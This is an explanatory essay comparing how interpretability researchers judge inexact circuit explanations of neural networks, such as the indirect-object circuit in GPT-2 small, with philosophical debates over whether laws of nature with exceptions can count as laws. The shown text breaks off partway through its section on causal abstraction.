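# What counts as a genuine explanation of a neural network when simple rules do not fit it exactly

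## What does it mean to explain a network's behaviour, and why do simple explanations leave things out?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by working out what its parts compute. An explanation usually consists of a small set of parts and a short rule that they carry out, and it rarely matches the network exactly. The parts reproduce most of the network's behaviour on some task, or the rule gives the same answer as the network in most cases but not all. Researchers therefore have to decide how much mismatch to accept. Philosophers of science have faced a similar problem in asking what makes a statement a law of nature.

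### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training automatically changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input, so they differ from input to input. The calculation passes through a series of layers, each working on the results of the layers before it.

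Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head attends to the text so far and copies in information from wherever its attention is greatest. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single position. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this additive layout makes transformers well suited to analysis, because a researcher can split the total into the contributions of single components.

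Researchers can inspect every weight and activation of a network they have on their own machines. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argued that even with this complete description, researchers cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They contrasted it with the code that defines and trains a network, which practitioners do understand and which can be under 100 lines long. On their account, the difference is that the code is compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found rules like that for Go, and any short list of Go maxims leaves out a great deal that matters to good play. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) reaches a similar view from the theory of algorithms. The full sequence of a network's matrices specifies a procedure, but an algorithm should be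 a succinct description of the programs that implement it, and the matrices are as long as the program itself.

Lillicrap and Kording were pessimistic about finding short descriptions of trained networks. They argued that a system with human-like abilities has to store many particulars about the world, such as that balloons come in rubber and foil and that clowns hold them, which no short rule can generate. They allowed that a lossy summary might be useful, as temperature and pressure summarise a gas without tracking its atoms. But they expected the analogy to fail for complex tasks because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. Their argument is about a system's abilities as a whole. A single narrow behaviour may still have a short description, and most work on circuits has studied narrow behaviours.

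*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The paper divides the work into three steps, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. On this definition, understanding comes in degrees, since knowledge can improve a prediction without making it perfect.

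### Circuits, interventions and ablation

Researchers can draw a network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanism" for the organisation inside the network that actually produces the behaviour, and treat a circuit as a way of describing it. The distinction matters because a description can be incomplete or wrong.

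To learn whether a component matters, researchers intervene by setting an internal value of the network and observe what changes downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, such as zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from a run on a different input. Zero is the crudest choice, since later components may rely on the activation's usual level and malfunction without it. An average removes only the information that varies across the averaged inputs and keeps what they have in common. Researchers can also run a circuit on its own by ablating everything outside it and observing what the network still does.

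### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit in a language model. Most earlier work had explained simple behaviours in small models, or complicated behaviours in larger models only in general terms. This paper tries to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the likely mistake is "John", the subject. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the average logit difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher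 logit 99.3% of the time.

A short rule solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether the network does something similar, Wang and colleagues ran it on a normal sentence but replaced the activations along one set of connections at a time with those from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference dropped sharply, they counted those connections as important. They worked backwards from the output, first finding the heads that act on it directly, then the heads that influence those, and so on towards the input. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

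| Class of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, through "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
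| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The account had some predictive power. If the network picks out the right name by detecting the repeated one, then repeating both names should make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, and the network preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone could, with enough effort, have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the task as a test case, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

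The circuit's share of the model depends on what one counts. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%, but only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. Wang and colleagues reported the second figure because each head in the circuit matters only at particular places in the sentence.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests that a good circuit should pass, and later work has largely kept them. In these tests, $M$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when everything outside $C$ is replaced with average values. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit with a set of its components $K$ also ablated.

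Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the network, so that the gap

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. For the indirect-object circuit the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. This is faithfulness in outputs, and only in their average.

A circuit can pass that test and still miss half of what is going on. Suppose a network contains two identical sub-circuits side by side, and either is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. Completeness guards against this by comparing circuit and network under interventions: for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

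$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. In the example, let $K$ be the sub-circuit that the researcher found. Ablating it leaves the proposed circuit empty while the network carries on with the other copy, and the gap is large.

Minimality asks that the circuit contain no idle parts. For each component $v$ in $C$ there should be some set $K$ of other components in the circuit such that

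$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In words, removing $v$ has to make a difference, at least once certain other parts are gone. The clause about other parts is there for redundancy, since a spare component looks useless for as long as the one it duplicates is working.

The indirect-object circuit had mixed results on the last two tests. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by barely 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to check because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then searched step by step for the subsets with the largest gaps and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the whole effect they were explaining. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not say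 what they had missed.

Current papers often state the criteria as proportions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)},$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the score with every component ablated. Its completeness is the same fraction computed for the network without the circuit, so a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. That is a weaker demand than the one from 2022, since it ablates the circuit only as a whole. For minimality, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) simply reports the fraction of the network's edges that the circuit keeps. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that even "minimal" has several senses. A circuit may break whenever one loses any single component and yet survive the loss of several together, as can happen when two components cancel each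 other out. The strictest sense requires that no smaller circuit of any composition would do.

### Why the criteria pull against each other

A whole network is a perfectly faithful and complete account of itself, but it is worthless as an explanation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives this as the reason that size must also count. A researcher can make the explanation smaller by discarding parts of the network, but almost every part contributes a little, so the smaller explanation leaves something out. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) looked for circuits that kept 1–2% of the 32,491 edges they counted in GPT-2 small and recovered at least 85% of performance. They expected larger circuits to be more faithful but less localised and harder to interpret.

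The backup name movers are an example of this conflict. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three regular name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. Those eight heads normally contribute little, so leaving them out makes the circuit smaller and barely changes its output. But the smaller circuit behaves quite differently from the network when the name movers are ablated. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a 13-head circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, against 0.46 for the full circuit, so it matched the network's output better with half the heads. Random and class-by-class ablations showed that it was much less complete, though the search for damaging subsets found similarly large gaps in both circuits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) concludes more generally that faithfulness measures how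 much performance a circuit can support, and that the intact model may depend on the circuit far less than this suggests.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether the 2022 circuit and the full network were equally likely to outperform each other on a given sentence, whether removing the circuit removed all trace of the ability, and whether every edge was needed. The circuit failed all three tests, and about 20% of its edges could be removed with little effect. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding on minimality, because they tested heads rather than edges and allowed themselves to ablate other heads first. Yet the circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing as much as 90% of the network, so it had clearly picked out something real.

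The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks, because a faithfulness score depends on the testing method as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with other reasonable methods. When they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the intact network did. Results on individual sentences also varied widely around the average.

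Some omissions came from the study's design. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running and did not explain them, although ablating all the MLPs after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1. Their averages came from sentences that also called for a name, so ablation preserved the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore accounts for the choice of "Mary" over "John" but not for the network's producing a name in the first place.

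Newer circuits have similar problems. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin on the task. A set of 189 did better than the intact model but was too large to meet the minimality criterion. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

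The rule "output the name that occurs only once" is arguably an explanation of what GPT-2 small does, because it connects the output to identifiable heads and let researchers work out which extra sentence would mislead the model. The missing 13% and the unexamined MLPs are reasons to call it an approximation instead, one that works for sentences like those in the 15 templates but perhaps not for others, since circuits can fail on new inputs. A sceptic could cite the gap of 3.09 and call the three steps a convenient fiction that yields the right name without describing how the network arrives at it. The measured percentages are compatible with all three views. Choosing among them requires reasons for accepting a given loss of faithfulness in return for a given gain in compactness, and reasons for thinking that a rule with exceptions can be true of a network at all.

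## What is a law on the best-system account, and can such a law be false?

Some true general statements are not laws of nature. No solid sphere of enriched uranium is a mile wide, and as far as anyone knows, no solid sphere of gold is either. The two statements have the same form, but only the one about uranium seems to be a law. That much uranium would explode long before anyone finished assembling it, whereas only a shortage of gold prevents a gold sphere of that size.

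Hall's *Humean Reductionism About Laws Of Nature* describes two kinds of theory about what makes the difference: those on which laws are only patterns in what happens, and those on which laws somehow govern what happens. The best-system account is the leading theory of the first kind. It holds that laws are the general statements in the system that best balances simplicity and strength, where strength is the amount of information the system gives about the world. In its standard form, the account does not allow inexact rules. It is still a natural place to look for reasons to accept them, because interpretability researchers weigh similar things when they choose between a large circuit and a small one.

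### From Mill to Lewis

In 1843, John Stuart Mill identified the laws of nature with the "fewest and simplest assumptions" from which the whole order of nature would follow. Frank Ramsey proposed a similar theory in the 1920s and later gave it up. David Lewis revived it in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals* and revised it over the next two decades. Schrenk (2007), in *The Metaphysics of Ceteris Paribus Laws*, hesitates to count Mill as a full member of this tradition, because Mill thought laws describe tendencies, which other causes can counteract, rather than what actually happens.

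On Lewis's view, the world consists entirely of particular facts about what is the case at each place and time, past and future, and the laws are a summary of those facts. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume, who argued that people observe one event following another but never a necessary connection between them.

The summary has to be a deductive system, a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Lewis considered all the deductive systems whose statements are true. Some are simpler than others, with fewer or shorter axioms, and some are stronger. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity and strength, and a regularity is a law if it belongs to that system. Nobody has to carry out the comparison, because, as Sider points out in *Accept no substitutes*, systems are abstract objects that have their simplicity and strength whether or not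 anyone considers them.

Simplicity and strength conflict, and a system can have one of them in full and still be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Laws of Nature* gives two extreme examples. A system that takes every truth as an axiom has maximal strength but no simplicity, while a system whose only axiom is 2 + 2 = 4 is very simple but contains no information about the world.

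Suppose a world contains only 1,000 coins, some copper and some zinc, and every copper coin weighs 3 grams and every zinc coin 2 grams. A complete list of each coin's metal and weight needs 2,000 entries. The statement "every coin is identical to itself" takes one line and gives no information about any coin. A system with the two axioms "all copper coins weigh 3 grams" and "all zinc coins weigh 2 grams" falls between these extremes. It is almost as short as the one-line statement, and it gives the weight of any coin whose metal is known. Adding a list of the metals would recover all 2,000 facts from 1,002 axioms. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, allowed such particular facts into the best system if they contribute enough, and suggested that some facts about the Big Bang might qualify. However, only the regularities in the system count as laws.

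The toy world also shows how the account separates laws from accidents. Suppose the five coins nearest the centre all happen to be zinc. The statement that they are zinc is true, but it is not a law, because adding it would lengthen the system and settle only five facts. The same reasoning excludes the statement about gold spheres. A later version of the encyclopedia's *Laws of Nature* entry notes that anyone could add that statement to any system as an axiom, but it would bring little of interest and make the system somewhat less simple. The statement about uranium needs no axiom of its own, since it plausibly follows from quantum theory and facts about uranium.

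Some laws give only chances, such as the chance that an atom will decay within an hour. For these Lewis added a third virtue, fit, which is the probability that a system assigns to the actual course of events. Suppose 60 out of 100 atoms decay within the hour. A system that gives each atom a 0.5 chance of decaying assigns that exact outcome a probability of

$$0.5^{100} \approx 7.9 \times 10^{-31},$$

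while a system that puts the chance at 0.6 assigns it

$$0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-30},$$

which is about 7.5 times higher. The second system has better fit. But 60 decays do not make it false that the chance was 0.5, because a chance of 0.5 is compatible with any number of decays. Fit therefore lets the account prefer one imperfect match to another without ever admitting a false statement.

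Critics have long raised two problems with these virtues. A system's simplicity depends on the language in which its axioms are written, and the right balance between the virtues may be a matter of human preference. Lewis answered the first by saying that the axioms should refer only to what he called perfectly natural properties. On the second, he hoped that one system would be so far ahead of the others that it would be best on any reasonable balance.

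### The requirement of truth

Lewis wrote in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that the ideal system "must be entirely true", and elsewhere he insisted that a law is at least a regularity without exceptions. On this account, a system must be true to be considered at all, so it cannot give up truth to gain more of the three virtues.

The best-system account allows only true systems to compete, for a good technical reason. If false systems could compete, and strength were simply the number of things a system implies, a contradiction would win easily, because it takes one line to write and every statement follows from it.

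The condition also excludes any generalization with a single exception. If coin 417 is copper but weighs 2 grams, "all copper coins weigh 3 grams" is false, so no eligible system can include it, although it gives the right weight for every other copper coin. The nearest true replacement of the same length is something like "all copper coins weigh 2 or 3 grams", which is nearly useless.

Actual science looks more like the world with coin 417 in it, or worse. Galileo's law of the pendulum gives the time of one complete swing as

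$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}},$$

where $l$ is the pendulum's length and $g$ the strength of gravity. For a pendulum one metre long it gives about 2.006 seconds. The formula assumes that all of the weight sits at a single point, that the pivot has no friction, that there is no air and that the swings are very small. No pendulum meets all of these conditions. Even without friction or air, a one-metre pendulum released at 20 degrees from the vertical takes about 2.021 seconds. Galileo knew that his conclusions would fail when applied to concrete cases, as Wheeler (2017), in *Humeanism and Exceptions in the Fundamental Laws of Physics*, recounts, and he blamed impediments such as friction. So the law is false of every pendulum that has ever existed, and physicists still teach it as a law.

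Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the most basic laws have the same defect. Newton's law of gravitation states that two bodies with masses $m$ and $m'$ at distance $r$ attract each other with the force $Gmm'/r^2$. If the bodies are also electrically charged, the total force between them is different, because it includes the electric force given by Coulomb's law. Cartwright concluded that "neither law by itself truly describes how the bodies behave". She took laws to describe the capacities of things, which are seen only when nothing interferes. Mill's account of tendencies was similar, but a Humean cannot accept such a view, since capacities go beyond what actually happens.

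John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith replied in 2002 that Newton's law gives one component of the force on a body and does not describe its motion, so it cannot misdescribe how the body moves. To predict motion, a physicist has to assume which other forces are present and derive an equation of motion for that system. The reply protects the law from Cartwright's counterexamples but is awkward for Lewis's account, because component forces are not among the observable events that a Humean wants laws to summarise. The equations of motion do describe such events, but there is a different one for every kind of physical system, and nobody regards all of them as laws.

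Defending a law with exceptions by adding "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, leads to a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange set out in 1993. Wheeler's example is the statement that a daily aspirin reduces the risk of a heart attack, which is false of people who take aspirin but also eat twice as much as they should. Someone could add a condition about diet, then others about exercise and genes, but the list would never end. If "other things being equal" stands for that unfinished list, the law has no definite content. If it means "except when it doesn't", the law is true whatever happens, so no evidence could count against it. Each repair below is meant to avoid this dilemma by allowing for exceptions without a vague proviso.

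### Naming the exceptions

Schrenk stayed closest to Lewis. He found a passage in *Counterfactuals* where Lewis allowed that a law violated once might survive with a clause "to permit the one exception", provided that it was still simple and strong enough. Schrenk called the result an index law and wrote it as

$$\forall u\,\bigl(Fu \wedge \neg @(x,y,z,t)u \supset Gu\bigr).$$

In words, everything that is F is also G, unless it is at the place $(x,y,z)$ at time $t$. In the toy world the law becomes "all copper coins except number 417 weigh 3 grams", which is true and nearly as simple as the original. Schrenk's argument relies on the fact that the account judges systems as wholes. The account already uses membership of the best system to separate laws from accidents, so he suggested that membership might also make up for a small lack of generality. He made a similar case for black holes, where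 the equations of general relativity break down. A theory that does not describe the inside of a black hole loses a little strength, but it can still be the best system if its rivals do worse overall.

Index laws avoid Lange's dilemma because the excluded region is definite. But as Wheeler objects, an index law has no exceptions once it includes the clause excluding that region, so Schrenk has not shown that a law can have any.

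The larger problem is the number of exceptions. It shows up in description length, the number of bits needed to state a rule or a rule together with its exceptions. Picking out one coin from 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a single exception adds little to the description. Naming 100 exceptions one by one takes about 1,000 bits. If 2 and 3 grams are the only weights, a plain list of every coin's weight takes no more than that. A more efficient code would shorten the list of exceptions, but the list would still be much longer than the two generalisations. Listing exceptions fails completely for Galileo's law, because the clause would have to exclude every pendulum.

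Schrenk accepted that a very messy world would have few laws or none. He also distinguished real exceptions from apparent ones, in which some other force masks the effect of a law that is still operating. Friction therefore produces only apparent exceptions to the pendulum law, which his proposal was never meant to cover. Wheeler finds this unhelpful because a Humean has trouble explaining what it means for a masked force to be operating, and because the exceptions that remain are closer to miracles than to anything scientists deal with. In 2014 Schrenk extended the idea to sciences such as biology by letting a law list the individuals it does not apply to. Wheeler replied that anyone could rescue any false generalisation this way, so the distinction between laws and accidents would disappear.

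### Lossy laws

In "Lossy Laws" (2001), David Braddon-Mitchell proposed changing the rules of the competition instead. He suggested that the best system might sacrifice some accuracy for a large gain elsewhere, as lossy compression does in computing. Lossless compression shrinks a file so that a computer can restore it exactly, while lossy compression discards some of the information and usually makes the file much smaller. In a passage that Wheeler quotes, Braddon-Mitchell put the point in terms of the oath that witnesses take in court. Lewis wanted as much of the whole truth as simplicity permits, and nothing but the truth. Braddon-Mitchell asked whether some violation of "nothing but the truth" might bring a system closer to the whole truth, or make it dramatically simpler and stronger.

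In the toy world with 100 odd coins, the lossy system consists of the original two generalisations, which give the right weight for 900 coins and the wrong weight for 100. Lewis's truth requirement disqualifies this system. Schrenk's method would attach a clause many times longer than the laws themselves. Braddon-Mitchell's version of the account can select the system as it stands, because its brevity more than makes up for the 100 errors. Such a generalisation is a lossy rule, meaning one that is shorter than an exact description because it gets some cases wrong.

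If a system may contain falsehoods, its strength can no longer be the number of things it implies, because false implications would count too. Strength has to be something like the number of things the system gets right. A lossy system also has to leave out some particular facts that Lewis would have been free to add. For example, "All copper coins weigh 3 grams", "coin 417 is copper" and "coin 417 weighs 2 grams" contradict one another, so a system that included all three would imply every statement.

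### Laws as compression algorithms

Wheeler concludes that lossy laws fit better with the algorithmic theory of laws. This theory holds that a law of nature is an algorithm, not a statement, and is part of the shortest possible description of all the data about the universe. The idea goes back to the physicist Ernst Mach, who thought laws were compact directions for reconstructing facts and saved people from recording each one. Several physicists and computer scientists have since defended versions of it.

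Wheeler explains the theory with a string of digits that begins

$$01101001100101101001011001101001\ldots$$

The Thue–Morse sequence looks random, but two rules generate it: replace every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. Starting from a single 0, the string grows to 01, then 0110, then 01101001, doubling in length at each step. After 20 steps it has more than a million digits, but the recipe has hardly grown. Wheeler compares the rules in this compressed version to the laws of nature, and the starting digit to the particular facts to which scientists apply those laws. A truly random string has no such recipe, so the shortest way to convey it is to write it out.

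Wheeler illustrates lossy compression with the JPEG format, which lets the user choose how far to shrink an image. A picture of a tree looks visibly worse at 5% of its original size than at 50%. The errors that appear when a computer reconstructs such a picture are called compression artefacts, and Wheeler argues that idealised laws have artefacts too. A student who measures a real pendulum and uses Galileo's formula to work out the strength of gravity will get a slightly wrong answer, because the formula assumes a weightless rod and a frictionless pivot. On this view, physicists knowingly accept the error to keep the formula short.

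James McAllister rejects the theory's basic premise, that laws compress raw data. Johann Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen matched the data available to him to within one part in 40,000. McAllister counts even this as a failure, because the formula does not return the exact numbers measured. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, answers that scientists can do what statisticians do, which is to fit a curve to the data and record how far each point lies from it. These distances are small numbers that take few bits to write down, so the curve and the distances together are shorter than the original list and still reproduce it exactly. Similarly, the two generalisations about the coins, plus a list of the odd coins, describe the weights exactly. If scientists keep the curve but discard the distances, they are left with a lossy law.

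McAllister also points out that local disturbances differ from one pendulum to the next, so no single rule could compress the data from all of them. Wheeler answers that simple rules can generate disorder. In one well-known computer model, each cell in a row switches on or off depending on its own previous state and those of its two neighbours, and the pattern is so irregular that an observer who saw only a small part of it would struggle to find the rule. This shows that a universe with simple laws could look like ours, but not that ours has such laws. Even if it does, scientists see only a small part of the universe and would still be working with lossy rules.

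Wheeler's two papers don't quite agree on whether an inexact rule can be a law of nature. The definition mentions the shortest description of all the data, and that description is exact. In the 2019 paper, Wheeler therefore identifies the laws of nature with lossless algorithms and treats lossy ones as rules that scientists adopt for practical purposes. This view explains why it is reasonable to use an inexact rule even though it is not strictly a law. In the 2017 paper, Wheeler counts some lossy laws as genuine laws of nature.

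### Scattered exceptions and ideal laws

A generalisation can be inexact in two ways. It can be exactly right about most cases and wrong about a few, like the coin generalisations, or slightly wrong about every case, like Galileo's law of the pendulum. Cartwright treated the failures of physical laws and of everyday generalisations as the same phenomenon, but Wheeler separates them. He keeps the name "ceteris paribus laws" for generalisations with scattered exceptions and calls those that are slightly wrong in every case "ideal laws".

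| | Ceteris paribus law | Ideal law |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Aspirin relieves headaches | Galileo's law of the pendulum |
| Exactly right in some cases | Yes | No |
| Wrong in some cases | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists can state the conditions under which it would hold exactly | No | Yes |
| Scientists can improve it step by step | No | Yes |
| It predicts where it will fail | No | Yes |

Improvement matters most here. For a pendulum released at an angle $\theta$ (in radians), a physicist can replace Galileo's formula with

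$$T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{l}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16}\right),$$

which removes nearly all of the error at 20 degrees. Further terms can allow for air resistance, the weight of the rod and so on. The ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the assumption that its molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation drops both assumptions:

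$$\left(p + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

Here $a$ measures the attraction between molecules and $b$ their size. Setting both to zero gives the ideal gas law. The corrections also show that the simple law is accurate enough when the gas is thin, because the terms with $a$ and $b$ then hardly matter.

Nothing comparable exists for aspirin. When it fails to relieve a headache, a doctor learns that something interfered, but usually cannot say what, or add a term to the generalisation that would have predicted the failure. Lewis's account would allow a law that states the success rate as a probability. Wheeler notes that such a law might predict well on average, but would not give conditions that explain when and why its predictions fail.

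The features in the table do not always occur together. The rule about coins, like the aspirin rule, is exactly right in most cases, but anyone with the list of odd coins could state all its exceptions. Wheeler grants that the line does not follow the boundaries between sciences either, and that natural selection may be an ideal law of biology. It is more useful to ask whether an inexact rule's errors are many and small or few and large, and whether anyone can predict where they will occur.

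### Can a false statement be a law?

The main objection to all of these proposals is that a false statement cannot be a law. *Laws of Nature*, a teaching handout on the work of the philosopher Barry Loewer, lists as one condition on a theory of laws that any regularity that counts as a law must be true. Lewis's laws automatically meet this condition, unlike lossy laws.

Those who hold this view need not think that inexact generalisations are bad science. Earman and Roberts (1999) argue that the laws of fundamental physics need no provisos, that nobody has given an acceptable account of ceteris paribus laws, and that the achievements of other sciences do not depend on having laws. Hall similarly reserves laws for fundamental physics and regards the "laws" of other sciences as a kind of causal generalisation. To allow for laws in other sciences, some philosophers have proposed giving each science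 its own best system, in its own vocabulary. But Backmann and Reutlinger point out in *Better Best Systems* that this proposal still counts only true generalisations as laws, so generalisations with exceptions do not qualify.

Lange replies that the objection takes too simple a view of laws. In *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (2002), he argues that a law need not correspond to an exceptionless regularity, and that a ceteris paribus clause can have a definite enough meaning. Schrenk describes Lange's earlier view that scientists learn during their training to tell a disturbance from a refutation, even though they cannot write down how. Russell (2024), in *How the laws of logic lie*, extends Cartwright's argument from physics to logic and defends idealisation as a legitimate tool there too, even though it makes some logical laws false. Both replies rely on how researchers work, and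 a critic can accept their account of that practice and still call the results useful falsehoods.

The algorithmic theory instead treats laws as instructions, and an instruction such as "replace every 0 with 01" is neither true nor false. But the question of truth still arises, because anyone who uses an algorithm to make predictions believes that its output will be close to the facts, and that belief is true or false.

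But the belief suggests a better reply, which is that a lossy rule is often shorthand for a true statement about how accurate the rule is and where. "Pendulums take exactly $2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$ to swing" is false, but "Heavy bobs on light rods in air, released at less than 20 degrees, take within 1% of $2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$" may well be true, once someone has specified how heavy and how light. The second is a general statement about real pendulums and only a little longer than the first, so Lewis could admit it to the competition without relaxing his truth requirement. The same goes for "at least 90% of coins have the weight that the rule gives". The reply does not help when nobody knows the accuracy or the conditions, as is usual with ceteris paribus laws.

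Bielińska (2026), in *Is the Best System Account of laws of nature really compatible with scientific practice?*, doubts that any version of the account can accommodate approximations. Newton's second law implies that a force of 1 newton gives a 1-kilogram body an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Bielińska finds no principled way to decide whether a body that accelerates at 1.2, or one that accelerates at 1.02, still supports the law. A scientist who fits a line to scattered measurements knows roughly what shape to expect and can judge by eye which points to ignore, but a deductive system contains no such judgement. This is an objection to a lossy system that leaves its tolerance unstated. If the tolerance is part of the statement, "within 2%" and "within 20%" are different candidates, each definitely true or false, and the remaining question is how to weigh the precision of the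 first against the wider coverage of the second.

Bielińska also considers Toby Friend's proposal that an idealised law gets its status as a law from a more accurate law behind it, as the ideal gas law does from van der Waals's equation. She objects that physicists treat both equations as laws, and that nobody knows of a more accurate law behind some idealised laws, such as Planck's law for the radiation of a perfectly black body.

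Giving up the truth requirement may also make laws too easy to find. Meyer (2025), in *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*, argues that even Lewis's strict version finds laws in worlds that have none, since some system will always be the best available. Allowing lossy systems makes this problem worse. Suppose the coins' weights were random, with half at 2 grams and half at 3. "Every coin weighs 2.5 grams" would be short and off by just half a gram, but it would capture only the coins' average weight. Braddon-Mitchell asked for a large gain in return for a loss of accuracy, and this example shows that brevity and a small error are not enough. A lossy law must also do much better than a rule that ignores the differences between cases.

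## How would the best-system account apply to a single network?

To apply Lewis's account to a neural network, a researcher has to decide what the facts are, what a system is and how to measure its virtues. The table shows one way to do this. The matching is a reconstruction, because interpretability researchers proposed most of the middle column to compare explanations of networks, not to extend a theory of laws.

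| Best-system account | Counterpart for a network | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Particular facts | All activations and outputs, on every input and under every intervention | Reconstruction |
| System | A simple causal model plus an alignment map | Standard in work on causal abstraction, though not under this name |
| Strength | The range of cases the model covers | Published measure |
| Truth | Degree of agreement with the network under intervention | Published measure |
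| Simplicity | Description length of the model and the map | Published in several versions |
| Law | A general statement in the best system, such as "this layer adds the first two numbers" | Reconstruction |

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. The alignment map matches internal states of the network to the variables they stand for. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, treats the trained network itself as a causal model whose variables are the activations and whose rules are the formulas of its layers. Asiaee adds that this only defines what happens when someone changes an activation, and does not mean the network has discovered causes in the outside world.

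The facts have to include the effects of interventions, because two networks can give the same outputs but compute them differently. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) treats a network's causal structure as the set of true statements about those effects.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the idea with a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third:

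$$S = x + y, \qquad \text{output} = S + z.$$

Under the alignment map, a group of activations at a location $L$ might stand for $S$. We cannot test this from ordinary outputs, because every correct way of adding three numbers gives the same total.

An interchange intervention can test whether $L$ holds $x + y$. The researcher runs the network on a source input, say (4, 5, 6), and records the activations at $L$, then runs it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at $L$ with the recorded ones. If $L$ holds $x + y$, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is also the causal model's output when someone sets $S$ to 9. An output of 6 would mean that the swap made no difference, and 15 would mean that $L$ already held the complete total.

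However, an output of 12 does not show that $L$ holds $x + y$, because a location that held $y + z$ would also produce 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The source input (4, 9, 5) distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the output is 16 if $L$ holds $x + y$ and 15 if it holds $y + z$. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

If the match holds for every intervention that the map can translate, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition, which in simplified notation requires that

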